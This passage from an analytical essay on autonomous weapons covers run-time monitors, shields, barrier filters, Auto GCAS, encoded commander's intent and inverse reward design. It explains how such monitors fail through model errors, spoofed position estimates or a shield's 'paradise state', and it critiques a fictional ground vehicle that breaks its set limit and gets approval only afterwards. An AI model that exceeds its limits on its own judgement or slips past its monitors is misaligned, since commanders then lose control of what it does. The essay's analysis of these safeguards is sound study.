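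The computation treats the mission as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. It finds every state from which the system can avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield then removes any action that could lead out of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more could enter before it may close again. This limit is derived from the conditions above rather than written into the rule. Similarly, a shield for a munition could use the time the munition needs to turn back to work out how far from the boundary a turn towards it becomes too risky.

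A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. With replacement, the learner may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on after training. If the shield failed in flight, the trained system might routinely propose forbidden actions.

### Control barrier functions and the braking example

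A monitor that waits until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible is safe but crude. Control barrier functions make the restriction gradual. Engineers define a number h(x) that depends on the vehicle's state x, such as its position and speed, so that the vehicle is safe as long as h(x) is zero or more. The software then limits how quickly h may fall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the condition as

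dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the planner wanted.

Take a ground vehicle that is driving straight towards the edge of its geofence at v = 30 m/s and can brake at a = 5 m/s². To stop, it needs

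v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m

If d is its distance from the boundary, the distance it has to spare is

h = d − v²/(2a)

Hobbs and colleagues use a formula of the same form for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle. At 200 m from the boundary, h is 110 m. At 90 m, h is zero, and the vehicle must immediately brake as hard as it can.

At a steady 30 m/s, h falls by 30 m every second. If the vehicle brakes at a rate b, its stopping distance shrinks as well, and h falls by only v(1 − b/a) per second. Suppose engineers allow h to fall each second by at most half its current value, so that α(h) = 0.5h. A vehicle still travelling at 30 m/s then faces these requirements:

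| Distance to boundary | h | Fastest permitted fall in h | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 110 m | 55 m/s | None |
| 150 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | None |
| 120 m | 30 m | 15 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 90 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s² |

The planner has a free hand until 150 m, after which the filter takes over more and more of the braking.

These figures assume a perfect position fix. If the position could be wrong by up to 50 m, the vehicle must keep its estimated position 90 + 50 = 140 m from the boundary when it approaches at full speed. Keeping 140 m from every edge would rule out about 5.5% of a box 10 km across, but 48% of a box 1 km across. Speed matters even more, since at 60 m/s the stopping distance alone is 360 m.

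A winged munition cannot stop, so it must turn before it reaches the boundary. If it flies at 30 m/s and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its tightest turn has a radius of v²/a, or 180 m. If it is flying straight at the boundary, it must start turning at least 180 m away, or 230 m away with the same 50 m position error.

Engineers disagree about which design to prefer. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a simple switch can cause chatter, in which control jumps abruptly between planner and backup, whereas barrier filters intervene smoothly but generally need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chatter as a problem with barrier filters, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem during operation. It favours Simplex for systems with limited computing resources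 and little time to react, which would include a small, cheap munition.

### What tests and service use have measured

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

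In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found one that spared both buildings, and it permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

These tests involved decisions about targets, and the governor applied its rules as written. The simulated drone identified the relevant objects correctly, so the tests did not measure whether a real drone could tell soldiers from mourners or notice the taxi. The weapons' damage figures were hypothetical. Arkin's group acknowledged that the research rested on a major assumption, that machines could eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman to ask the Department of Defense whether it meant to use the design.

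Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings: robots on small grids, a car driving round a block, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the car with one never crashed. Computing a shield took at most two seconds for the grids, the car and the tank. In most cases the shielded software also learned faster.

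The submarine game includes combat, but the shield did not restrict what the player shot at. Its rules covered only surfacing. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without a rescued diver while it still had plenty of oxygen. The learner had to work from images of the screen, whereas the shield took its readings directly from the simulator. A monitor on a weapon has to estimate the true state of the world from sensors, which may be the same ones that the planner uses.

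More recent work has made shields easier to build and added opponents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a small grid world, so the user does not have to write or inspect it. One world has a slippery floor beside lava, so the shield uses the probability that the learner will ever touch the lava. In the other, an adversary tries to catch the learner. The researchers compared unshielded training with shields set to several risk thresholds, averaging five runs for each. They believe the shield's worst-case assumptions about the adversary let the learner concentrate on its task. Although this test includes an opponent, the task does not involve selecting targets.

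The best evidence from real use comes from fighter aircraft. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS took control while his instructor was still shouting at him over the radio to recover, and it levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

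According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 flew into the ground, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, known as Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. Both organisations helped create Auto GCAS, and each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, as in two cases over a Nevada range described by Popular Science, in which the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

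Auto GCAS shows that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a failing controller, at full speed and without human help. The controller in these cases was a pilot, but the same method would work with a neural network. However, the ground is fixed and undisguised, and one manoeuvre is usually enough to avoid it. The system also takes no account of targets. Its first save came during a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and it would have pulled the aircraft away from the ground whatever the pilot was shooting at.

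In 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also flew learned control software in the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. They measured whether the software could manoeuvre effectively and follow the safety rules of air combat training. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, so the flights did not test software safeguards alone. The opponent was known in advance and nobody fired a weapon, so the software did not have to decide whom to attack.

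### When the guarantee fails

The proofs behind these designs assume that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is right, that the estimated state is close enough to the true one, and that the rule expresses what people want. If any of these assumptions is false, a small program can satisfy its proof and still let the weapon do harm.

As an example of an error in the model, suppose the ground is wet and the vehicle in the geofence example can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 112.5 m to stop. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² may not trigger braking until the vehicle is 90 m from the boundary. The vehicle then crosses the boundary at about 13 m/s and stops 22.5 m outside it.

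Shields can fail more abruptly. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an event that the model rules out moves the shield into a "paradise state", where it treats every action as safe and so stops restricting anything. The proof remains valid because it covers only environments that match the model. Ames and colleagues show that a barrier filter, by contrast, steers the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside its safe set. Engineers could also give a shield a fallback for surprises, such as circling, but they would have to choose one without relying on the model that has just failed.

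An error in the estimated state is harder to detect. With a 140 m margin, the vehicle can tolerate a position error of 50 m. If the error is 200 m in the wrong direction, the vehicle is already 60 m beyond the boundary when it begins to brake, and it stops 150 m outside. An enemy may cause such an error deliberately. Auto GCAS tests its inputs for failures, because a faulty navigation system could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. These tests help when a sensor has a failure that another sensor can reveal.

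Software can enforce a rule without error even when the rule is wrong. If the target profile includes civilian weather radars, a monitor that checks targets against the profile will approve every attack on one. Hobbs and colleagues quote a source that calls specification (writing down exactly what a system must do) "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

Separate rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its geofence at the same time. A design with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. That is probably right for a training flight, but if the boundary keeps an armed munition away from a town, the commander might prefer the munition to crash. The engineers have to ask the commander beforehand, because the monitor follows whatever order of priority the engineers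 give it.

### Rules that need judgement

Most of these designs enforce rules about distance, speed and time. Soldiers also have to follow rules about who people are, what they intend and how much harm is justified in an attack.

| Rule | What the software needs | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the box | Position and speed, with limits on their error | Where to draw the box |
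| No attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital | The target's position and an up-to-date list | Which buildings belong on the list |
| Attack only radars that are transmitting | Signal readings | Whether the profile fits only enemy radars |
| Attack only combatants | Each person's role and conduct | What that conduct means |
| Spare anyone who is surrendering | A person's intention | Whether the gesture is genuine |
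| No disproportionate attack | Expected civilian harm and military advantage | How much harm the advantage justifies |

A computer can work out from coordinates whether a point is inside the box, but no similar calculation can establish whether someone is a combatant. A camera may detect a rifle, but a farmer, a policeman and a soldier can all carry one. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses legal protection from attack while doing so, so the same person in the same clothes can be a lawful target in the morning but not in the afternoon.

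Surrender also depends on intention. Suppose the crew of an enemy radar see the munition, switch off their transmitter and walk away with their hands up. A sensor for radar signals can detect only that the transmission has stopped, which would also happen if the crew were hiding or preparing to move. A camera could show the raised hands, but engineers would need to train its software to recognise many ways of surrendering, and some soldiers may fake the gesture.

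An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Arkin's prototype applied this rule with a table that ranked a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage from none to high. The table permitted low damage for importance 2, medium damage for 3 and 4, and high damage for 5. His group described these values as purely hypothetical. In a working system, people would need to choose them, so the governor would apply a judgement that somebody had made before the mission. If the friendly aircraft turned back and the radar no longer mattered, the radar's importance ranking would stay the same until someone changed it.

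Annett and Giordano go further in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), arguing that the ability to assess proportionality, collateral risk and legal status "exists solely within human reasoning". They want people to evaluate and approve each engagement, though they also favour building moral and legal limits into the machine. Their claim about human reasoning is an untested opinion and may be too broad. With good data, for example, software can estimate how many people are likely to be inside a blast radius.

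The claim that software can monitor a weapon's position is easier to defend than the claim that it can monitor proportionality. Engineers can check a position monitor against a ground survey. They have no similar reference for a proportionality monitor, because two competent commanders may disagree about the same facts. A test could show only that the software agrees with the people who labelled the test cases.

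### Replies from defenders of monitors

A monitor that can only veto attacks does not need to recognise every lawful target to be useful. If it blocks one attack on a hospital, it has made the weapon safer, provided nothing else changes. But a commander might approve a larger search area because the weapon has a monitor, and so lose some of that benefit. A monitor that takes over the steering can also cause harm of its own, which is why the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

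Arkin compares the machine with soldiers, who also misidentify targets and break the law, and he expects that robots may eventually behave better. On this view, a governor that sometimes misjudges a situation could still save lives. The comparison is fair, but it requires error rates for soldiers and machines under similar conditions, and simulations with correctly identified targets do not provide them.

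Another reply is to set conservative thresholds, so that the weapon attacks only when its confidence in a match is very high. In the full search box of the earlier example, the munition averages one false match and one true one, so half of its matches are wrong. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the chance of a false match from 0.5% to 0.05% per vehicle but makes the munition miss 30% of genuine radars. It then averages 0.1 false matches and 0.7 true ones, so about seven matches in eight are right.

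The stricter threshold works only if the recogniser's certainty figure matches how often it is right. A recogniser may misidentify a lorry of a type absent from its training data with 99% certainty, and a higher threshold does little to prevent such mistakes. Commanders will also resist a monitor that blocks too many valid attacks. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot suggested that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers studied when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. A commander whose munitions repeatedly fail to attack real radars has a similar reason to lower the threshold, but the added risk would fall on bystanders.

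The most convincing reply is to confine the rules to what sensors can establish. A munition doesn't have to determine who is a combatant if it may attack only vehicles that emit a military radar signal, or assess civilian harm if it may never attack within 300 metres of any building on its map. People make the difficult judgements before launch and express them as limits on signals and distances, which the monitor then enforces.

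Such substitutes have to be stricter than the rules they replace, because they must be safe in cases that planners cannot examine individually. The 300-metre rule would block an attack on an enemy radar beside an empty barn, leaving the friendly aircraft exposed to that radar. It would also fail to protect a family camping in an open field next to another radar, because the map does not show them. Planners could add a rule against attacking when the camera detects people nearby, but the monitor would then depend on a recogniser again, and the radar's own crew would trigger the rule.

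## Giving the machine the commander's intent

A ban on attacks within 300 metres of a building protects an empty barn but not a family in a tent, because the rule doesn't include the reason for it. An officer who knew the reason would probably handle both cases correctly. Critics of fixed rules therefore want the weapon to carry that reason in a form it can use.

In the earlier ceasefire example, the munition broke none of its limits when it destroyed a radar that no longer threatened anyone. Planners could add a rule about ceasefires, but it would not cover a case where aircraft turn back because of bad weather. An enemy who works out the rules can also exploit them, for example by parking every radar beside a barn. An operator who knows what the rules are for can fill such gaps while the radio link works, but once it fails, the weapon has only the rules to go on.

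### How mission command works

Armies have had the same problem with human subordinates. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual solution to the period when armies grew too large for their communications. Helmuth von Moltke, a 19th-century Prussian field marshal, selected and trained officers who could predict one another's actions without direct contact. The Prussian method, *Auftragstaktik* or mission-type tactics, developed into what Western armies call mission command.

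Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to them. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a retreating column can cross. At ten o'clock the column starts crossing at a ford upstream instead. The captain's orders are still to hold the bridge, but a captain who knows the commander's intent can move to protect the ford. Armies call this disciplined initiative. The subordinate may change the task to serve its purpose, within the commander's limits.

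### The proposal for meaningful human command

Diplomats and lawyers often ask for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which usually means that a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that constant supervision requires a radio link that the enemy can attack, and loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. The commander delegates authority to the machine by stating an intent, and the machine chooses its own actions within it. Responsibility stays with the human chain of command.

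This works only if a machine can do what mission command asks of a subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues revise an assessment that R. J. Bunker made in 2020 of which principles machines can meet:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between commander and machine | Not met | Not met |
| A common understanding of the mission | Partly met | Met, as functional confidence |
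| Working from the commander's intent | Partly met | Met |
| Following orders that set a result but not a method | Partly met | Met |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly met | Met, within set bounds |
| Accepting risk | Met | Met |

Trust stays at "not met" because the machine cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the machine. The four upgrades rest partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle.

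In the story, the vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. From the three routes it offers, the commander picks one that is partly under trees, and orders it to put concealment ahead of speed and to send a notification and a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander receives the news during the detour and approves.

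Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should. A soldier's life was at stake, but the vehicle exceeded a numerical limit because its software ranked the purpose above the limit, and the commander approved only afterwards. The commander might have chosen 5% for a reason the vehicle had not been given, such as friendly shelling planned for the area later. With the same freedom, the radar-hunting munition could strike outside its box to protect the aircraft, whereas Directive 3000.09 would require it to break off or obtain an operator's input. The story is also not evidence that machines are capable of disciplined initiative, because its authors decided what the vehicle does.

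Hepworth and colleagues distinguish a "functional model" of the mission, its objectives, its constraints and the commander's intent from subjective human understanding, which they do not claim the vehicle has. The captain at the bridge knows what a retreat is and why soldiers want to survive one, and can apply that knowledge to events that nobody mentioned. A functional model only has to produce suitable actions. If it represents radars, aircraft and time but has no variable for a ceasefire, the munition cannot take a ceasefire into account.

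Language models weaken this contrast somewhat, because they have learned a great deal from text about ceasefires, hospitals and retreats. But it is hard to test whether such a model would apply that knowledge reliably on a munition. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but that the machine's side of shared understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

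### Instructions for a time when nobody can intervene

The phrase "meaningful human command" came from the philosopher Kate Devitt, who used it for a more cautious idea. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Similarly, in an *advance control directive*, people with the authority to use force would decide, without time pressure and with expert advice, which actions an autonomous system may take later, when they cannot follow events closely enough to decide.

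Devitt has in mind systems that act faster than people can think, systems so slow that people lose concentration, and swarms too large to follow. Before signing a directive, the people responsible would rehearse with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system's decisions and speed up a slow system's so that people could examine them at a human pace. The signed directive would serve as an explicit contract that investigators could compare with the system's actions after an incident.

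The medical comparison is imperfect because patients who misjudge their future wishes bear the consequences, while a commander's mistake falls mostly on other people. Devitt offers a method for drawing up directives but leaves their legal and ethical content to later work. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract to be meaningful.

Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, made a more practical proposal in 2025 for West Point's Modern War Institute. He wants a drone to revert to a stored version of the commander's intent when it loses its link. He concentrates on the intent's "key tasks", the main activities a force must perform, because these are the easiest part to turn into machine inputs.

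In his example, jamming cuts several reconnaissance drones off from their operators. Each flies to a series of pre-set areas and compares what its camera detects with a ranked list of enemy systems. If it finds a match, it works out the target's coordinates. It then flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can transmit the coordinates, and people decide whether to fire. Corbett says the component technologies exist but no single military drone combines them. He also says little work has been done on translating written intent for military use.

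Corbett's drones would cope well with a lost link, but they would continue a search after the reason for it had gone, because their key tasks specify what to do next but not why. In reconnaissance, this would waste fuel. With the armed munition, it could lead to the pointless strike described in the ceasefire example.

### What an encoded intent would contain

A more complete encoding must include the purpose as well as the tasks and limits. *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) outlines a language called RECITAL that combines rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfers of authority. People usually pass these on separately, which McDermott and Folds consider a common cause of failure. They draw on earlier work that divides an intent statement into a purpose, key actions, an end state and "expressives", which convey additional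 intent. RECITAL is a concept with a prototype user interface, and no weapon uses it.

*Synthesized Command & Control* proposes embedding intent and constraints in the AI system instead of relying on a person to step in occasionally. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the proposal separates what should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, from what has to change quickly. A munition could then revise its route every second while keeping the same purpose.

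For the radar-hunting munition, an encoded intent might have six parts. The entries below are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for the munition |
|---|---|
| End state | No working enemy radar threatens the aircraft that cross the box at minute 30 |
| Ordered priorities | 1. Avoid harm to civilians and friendly forces. 2. Keep radars from operating during the crossing. 3. Destroy radars |
| Hard constraints | Attack only transmitting military radars, inside the box, before minute 30, and never within 500 metres of a listed hospital |
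| Risk limits | At least 95% confidence in the match; at most a 1% estimated chance that a civilian is within the blast radius |
| Assumptions | The aircraft are still coming; there is no ceasefire; the position error is below 50 metres. If one fails, cancel the attack |
| Fallback behaviour | Report if possible, circle over empty ground in the north-west corner, and dive into it at minute 30 |

A run-time monitor like the one described earlier would enforce the hard constraints. The order of the priorities matters because the munition has to choose between options that all satisfy those constraints. Some evidence suggests that ranked priorities convey intent well to people. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular actions with statements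 ranking considerations such as risk and cost. The ranked statements led to closer agreement about the intent and to better adaptation.

The assumptions are the hardest part to use. The munition can estimate its own position error, but no sensor on board can detect that pilots 200 km away have turned back. Planners could replace the assumption with something the munition can check, such as a coded message every ten minutes, and have it cancel the attack if a message fails to arrive. An enemy could then stop the mission by jamming the message, so the commander has to decide in advance whether a needless attack or a needless cancellation would be worse.

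### When the radar moves beside a hospital

Suppose the munition detects a radar at minute 12. The radar's crew turns it off, drives away and starts transmitting again at minute 14, 200 metres from a listed hospital. The signal matches the target profile with 97% confidence, which is above the required minimum, but the monitor blocks the attack because the radar is too close to the hospital.

A munition with only rules would now look for another radar. The encoded intent gives it more options, because the end state requires the radar to be unable to threaten the aircraft, which is possible without destroying the radar. If the radar's crew has seen the munition and switches the radar off again for fear of attack, staying overhead may protect the aircraft better than searching elsewhere. If the radar keeps transmitting, the munition can help most by reporting the radar's position so that the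 aircraft can take another route.

With a working link, the report takes seconds. If jamming has cut the link, the munition can use Corbett's approach and fly back to where the link last worked. Flying 6 km at 30 m/s takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The operator would hear about the radar before minute 18 and have about 12 minutes to redirect the aircraft. The munition could return by minute 21, in case the radar had moved away from the hospital.

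The munition must not repeat the ground vehicle's reasoning about its 5% limit by concluding that saving the aircraft justifies ignoring the 500-metre limit. The radar may still be a lawful target, and a commander who had weighed the danger to the patients might approve a strike, but someone who can be held responsible must make that decision.

Now suppose that the building is a field hospital that opened yesterday and is not on the list. No hard constraint applies, and if the software detects only people in the open, its estimate of the civilian risk may stay below 1%. The camera detects a large red cross on the roof, but a weapon with only the written rules would still attack. To hold back, the munition must be able to treat the rule about listed hospitals as a sign that the people who wrote it cared about hospitals in general.

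### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a mathematical version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A reward function gives outcomes a numerical score, and a machine normally maximises that score exactly as its designer wrote it. Under inverse reward design, the machine treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted. This evidence is good for situations the designer had in mind and weak for others.

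In simplified notation, the probability that w is the true objective is

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp[β × V(s, w, M)] / Z(w)

Here s is the stated objective and M is the set of situations the designer had in mind. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone considers the statement. V(s, w, M) measures how well a machine that followed s in those situations would do by the standard of w. The number β measures how reliably designers choose good statements. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every statement the designer could have written, so that their probabilities sum to one.

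Suppose the munition's true objective is either A or B. Under A, destroying a radar earns 10 points and damaging a hospital loses no points. Under B, destroying a radar also earns 10, but damaging a hospital loses 100. The designer wrote "10 points per radar" but could have written "10 points per radar, but no attacks beside hospitals". Let β be 0.1.

If the designer had only open desert in mind, both statements lead to the same behaviour, so the designer would choose each with a probability of one half, whether they wanted A or B. Their silence about hospitals is then no evidence either way, and a 50% prior probability for B stays at 50%. If the designer had pictured a radar beside a hospital, they would choose the short statement with a probability of 73% if they wanted A, but only about 0.01% if they wanted B, because it would lead to a score of −90. The probability of B then drops from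 50% to about 0.02%.

In the desert case, suppose the munition finds a radar beside the new field hospital. An attack scores 10 under A and −90 under B, so its expected score is −40. Holding fire scores zero, so the munition should hold fire. If B had a prior probability of only 5%, an attack's expected score would be +5, and a machine that maximised the expected score would attack.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend more caution. Their planner samples possible objectives in proportion to their probability and judges each action by its worst score under any objective in the sample. If B has a probability of 5%, a sample of 50 includes it 92% of the time, so the munition nearly always holds fire. If the designer had considered hospitals and still written the short statement, B would appear in fewer than 1% of samples, and this method would almost always let the attack go ahead. A prohibition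 on attacking hospitals therefore belongs among the hard constraints, where inference cannot remove it.

The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds where the designer had not anticipated lava. Planners that optimised the stated reward literally tended to drive across the lava, while planners that used inverse reward design tended to go round it. The detour did little harm there, but a munition that holds fire may leave a radar free to shoot down an aircraft. The method also requires software that can recognise novelty, and it is as cautious about welcome surprises as about dangerous ones, so a munition that has never encountered snow might hold fire on every target in a snowfield.

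### From written orders to machine plans

Commanders do not write reward functions, so someone or something has to translate their orders into them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the US Defense Autonomous Weapons Group, wants people to command machines in plain language that expresses effects, constraints, timing and priorities, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. McDowell and colleagues imagine army staff telling a planning system to take an enemy position, to stay a certain height above mountains, or to approach from another direction. They illustrate the idea with invented accounts by future soldiers.

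Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich tested a planner of this type in the companion study *COA-GPT* (2024), using a military version of the video game StarCraft II. A language model received a written mission and a description of the forces, then quickly produced plans that a person could correct in plain language. The researchers compared the plans' results in the game, including casualties, with those of plans produced by reinforcement learning. The results show that a language model can turn an order into a workable plan, but they are poor evidence that the plan follows the commander's intent, because a plan can win the game and still disregard something the commander wanted.

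DARPA's CODORD programme aims to translate written regulations into logic, so that software can explain each answer with a proof that cites the original documents. SoldierMod reports a suggestion that the same technique could convey commander's intent. A proof would help a commander check the munition's reasoning before launch, but it would be only as reliable as the translation of the commander's stated intent into logic.

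The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Dstl (2026), has developed a messaging standard called Assured Intent Messaging. In a trial in Texas in March 2026 involving ten suppliers, one operator used it to direct sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target-designation equipment and real ground-launched missiles together. The messages are small enough for weak or disrupted networks, and their common format avoids errors from converting data between systems. The trial showed that machines from different makers can exchange instructions. Conveying intent requires this but is much harder, and Dstl has published no measure of how often the machines' actions matched what the operator wanted.

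### What In the Moment measured

The best published measurements come from medicine. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which experts disagree. These decisions have no agreed right answer to score an algorithm against, so researchers measure how closely the algorithm's choices resemble those of a particular trusted person. Most of the work concerns triage, deciding which casualties to treat first.

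*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios for this purpose. Each scenario offers several choices, labelled by how far they reflect attributes such as fairness or risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software that changes a language model's prompt so that the model decides like someone with chosen attributes. Kitware, an American software company in the programme, uses a different method, explained in its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attributes, and simple arithmetic, rather than the model, then selects the option closest to the target person's profile.

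Kitware (2025) scores a system as one minus the gap between its average attribute value and the target value. If the target for risk aversion is 0.8 and the system averages 0.6, the score is 0.8. The company reports that its method raised the average score by 31% over an unadjusted system and did better on most, but not all, targets.

The programme has also tested whether people notice how closely an AI system matches them. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched them to different degrees. When participants had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched system 85% of the time. The programme's target for its second phase was to raise this figure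 from 60% to 85%.

Trust ratings depended much less on the match. The correlation was 0.22 or 0.23, so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a related trial that Dstl ran with British medics in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions came from AI. Dstl has not yet published the results.

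These findings show that developers can adjust a language model towards a person's priorities and measure the effect, which is more than the military planning trials have achieved. But a medic's priorities differ from a commander's order. The participants knew the patients' conditions, no enemy was trying to deceive the system, and nobody measured whether the system would recognise that its task no longer served a purpose.

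A close match can also be undesirable. One of the attributes measures how far a medic favours casualties from their own unit, whereas the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A system that copied a medic with a strong preference for comrades would break that rule too. A commander's preferences likewise need legal limits that the encoding cannot override.

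### Officers also misread one another

Holder describes a field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck that comes closer to measuring fidelity to intent, although it involved no machines. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and the company commanders under them used these to write their own orders. Shattuck then changed the situation. In one version, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the larger purpose. In the other, it finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged whether their subordinates' responses matched what they had intended.

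Only 17 of 32 responses matched, and 6 of those matched poorly, so about a third were good. Officers who had worked together longer did not do significantly better. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay". Holder also cites an analysis of 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the army's guidance.

If trained officers misread each other half the time, a machine does not have to be perfect to match them. But the shared understanding that mission command depends on may also be much weaker than its supporters assume, and anything unclear in the commander's statement would carry over into the munition's instructions. A hundred munitions with the same software will also all make the same mistake, whereas two officers who misread an order will probably do so differently.

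Researchers could test a machine with Shattuck's experiment. Commanders would write an intent, software or an officer would respond to an unexpected change, and the commanders would judge the response without knowing which had produced it. They would also have to judge the responses in one another's cases, because a system that satisfies one commander may be unacceptable to another.

Rehearsal can close some of the gaps before launch. Human subordinates give a back brief, explaining the plan to the commander in their own words, and the ground vehicle in the story does the same. The munition's software could instead present cases and its planned response to each, such as a radar 200 metres beyond the boundary, a hospital missing from the list, or aircraft that turn back. The commander would correct any response that looked wrong. This resembles Devitt's simulations and shares their limitation,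 since people can rehearse only the situations that they think of or the software generates.

### Freedom to hold back without freedom to attack

Even when the intent is well rehearsed, a machine that may reinterpret its orders can use that freedom to depart from them, and the commander's purpose will often supply a justification. The same reasoning supports both the ground vehicle's detour and a strike outside the box. A commander who allows the first may find it hard to rule out the second, especially if the software's goals come from training and may change during a long mission.

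One remedy is to let the machine use the commander's intent to cancel, delay or report an attack that no longer serves its purpose, but not to justify an attack that the written limits forbid. The munition could then spare the unlisted field hospital without being allowed to strike beside the listed one. Engineers can enforce the ban on forbidden attacks with a monitor, because it only has to check that each attack stays within the original limits. A faulty interpretation of the intent could still needlessly cancel or delay an attack, but it could not widen the set of permitted targets.

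Restraint can also harm people. If the munition mistakes a painted cross for a hospital, it may spare a radar that then helps shoot down an aircraft, and an enemy who learns about the rule will paint more crosses. The same restriction would have kept the ground vehicle behind the fallen tree while its patient waited for surgery. A commander could reasonably give an unarmed ambulance more freedom than a munition, because a wrong detour is usually easier to correct than a wrong strike. A person would have to authorize any exception to the munition's limits, and would need a working link to do so.

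## Keeping a human able to stop the weapon

An operator with a working link can also call off an attack that every rule permits. Supporters of human control consider this the only general safeguard against errors nobody foresaw. Limits set before launch cap the damage from such an error but cannot detect it. Monitors and encoded intents cover only what their designers thought of. An operator who hears about a ceasefire or sees a white flag can stop the attack even if no engineer considered the case.

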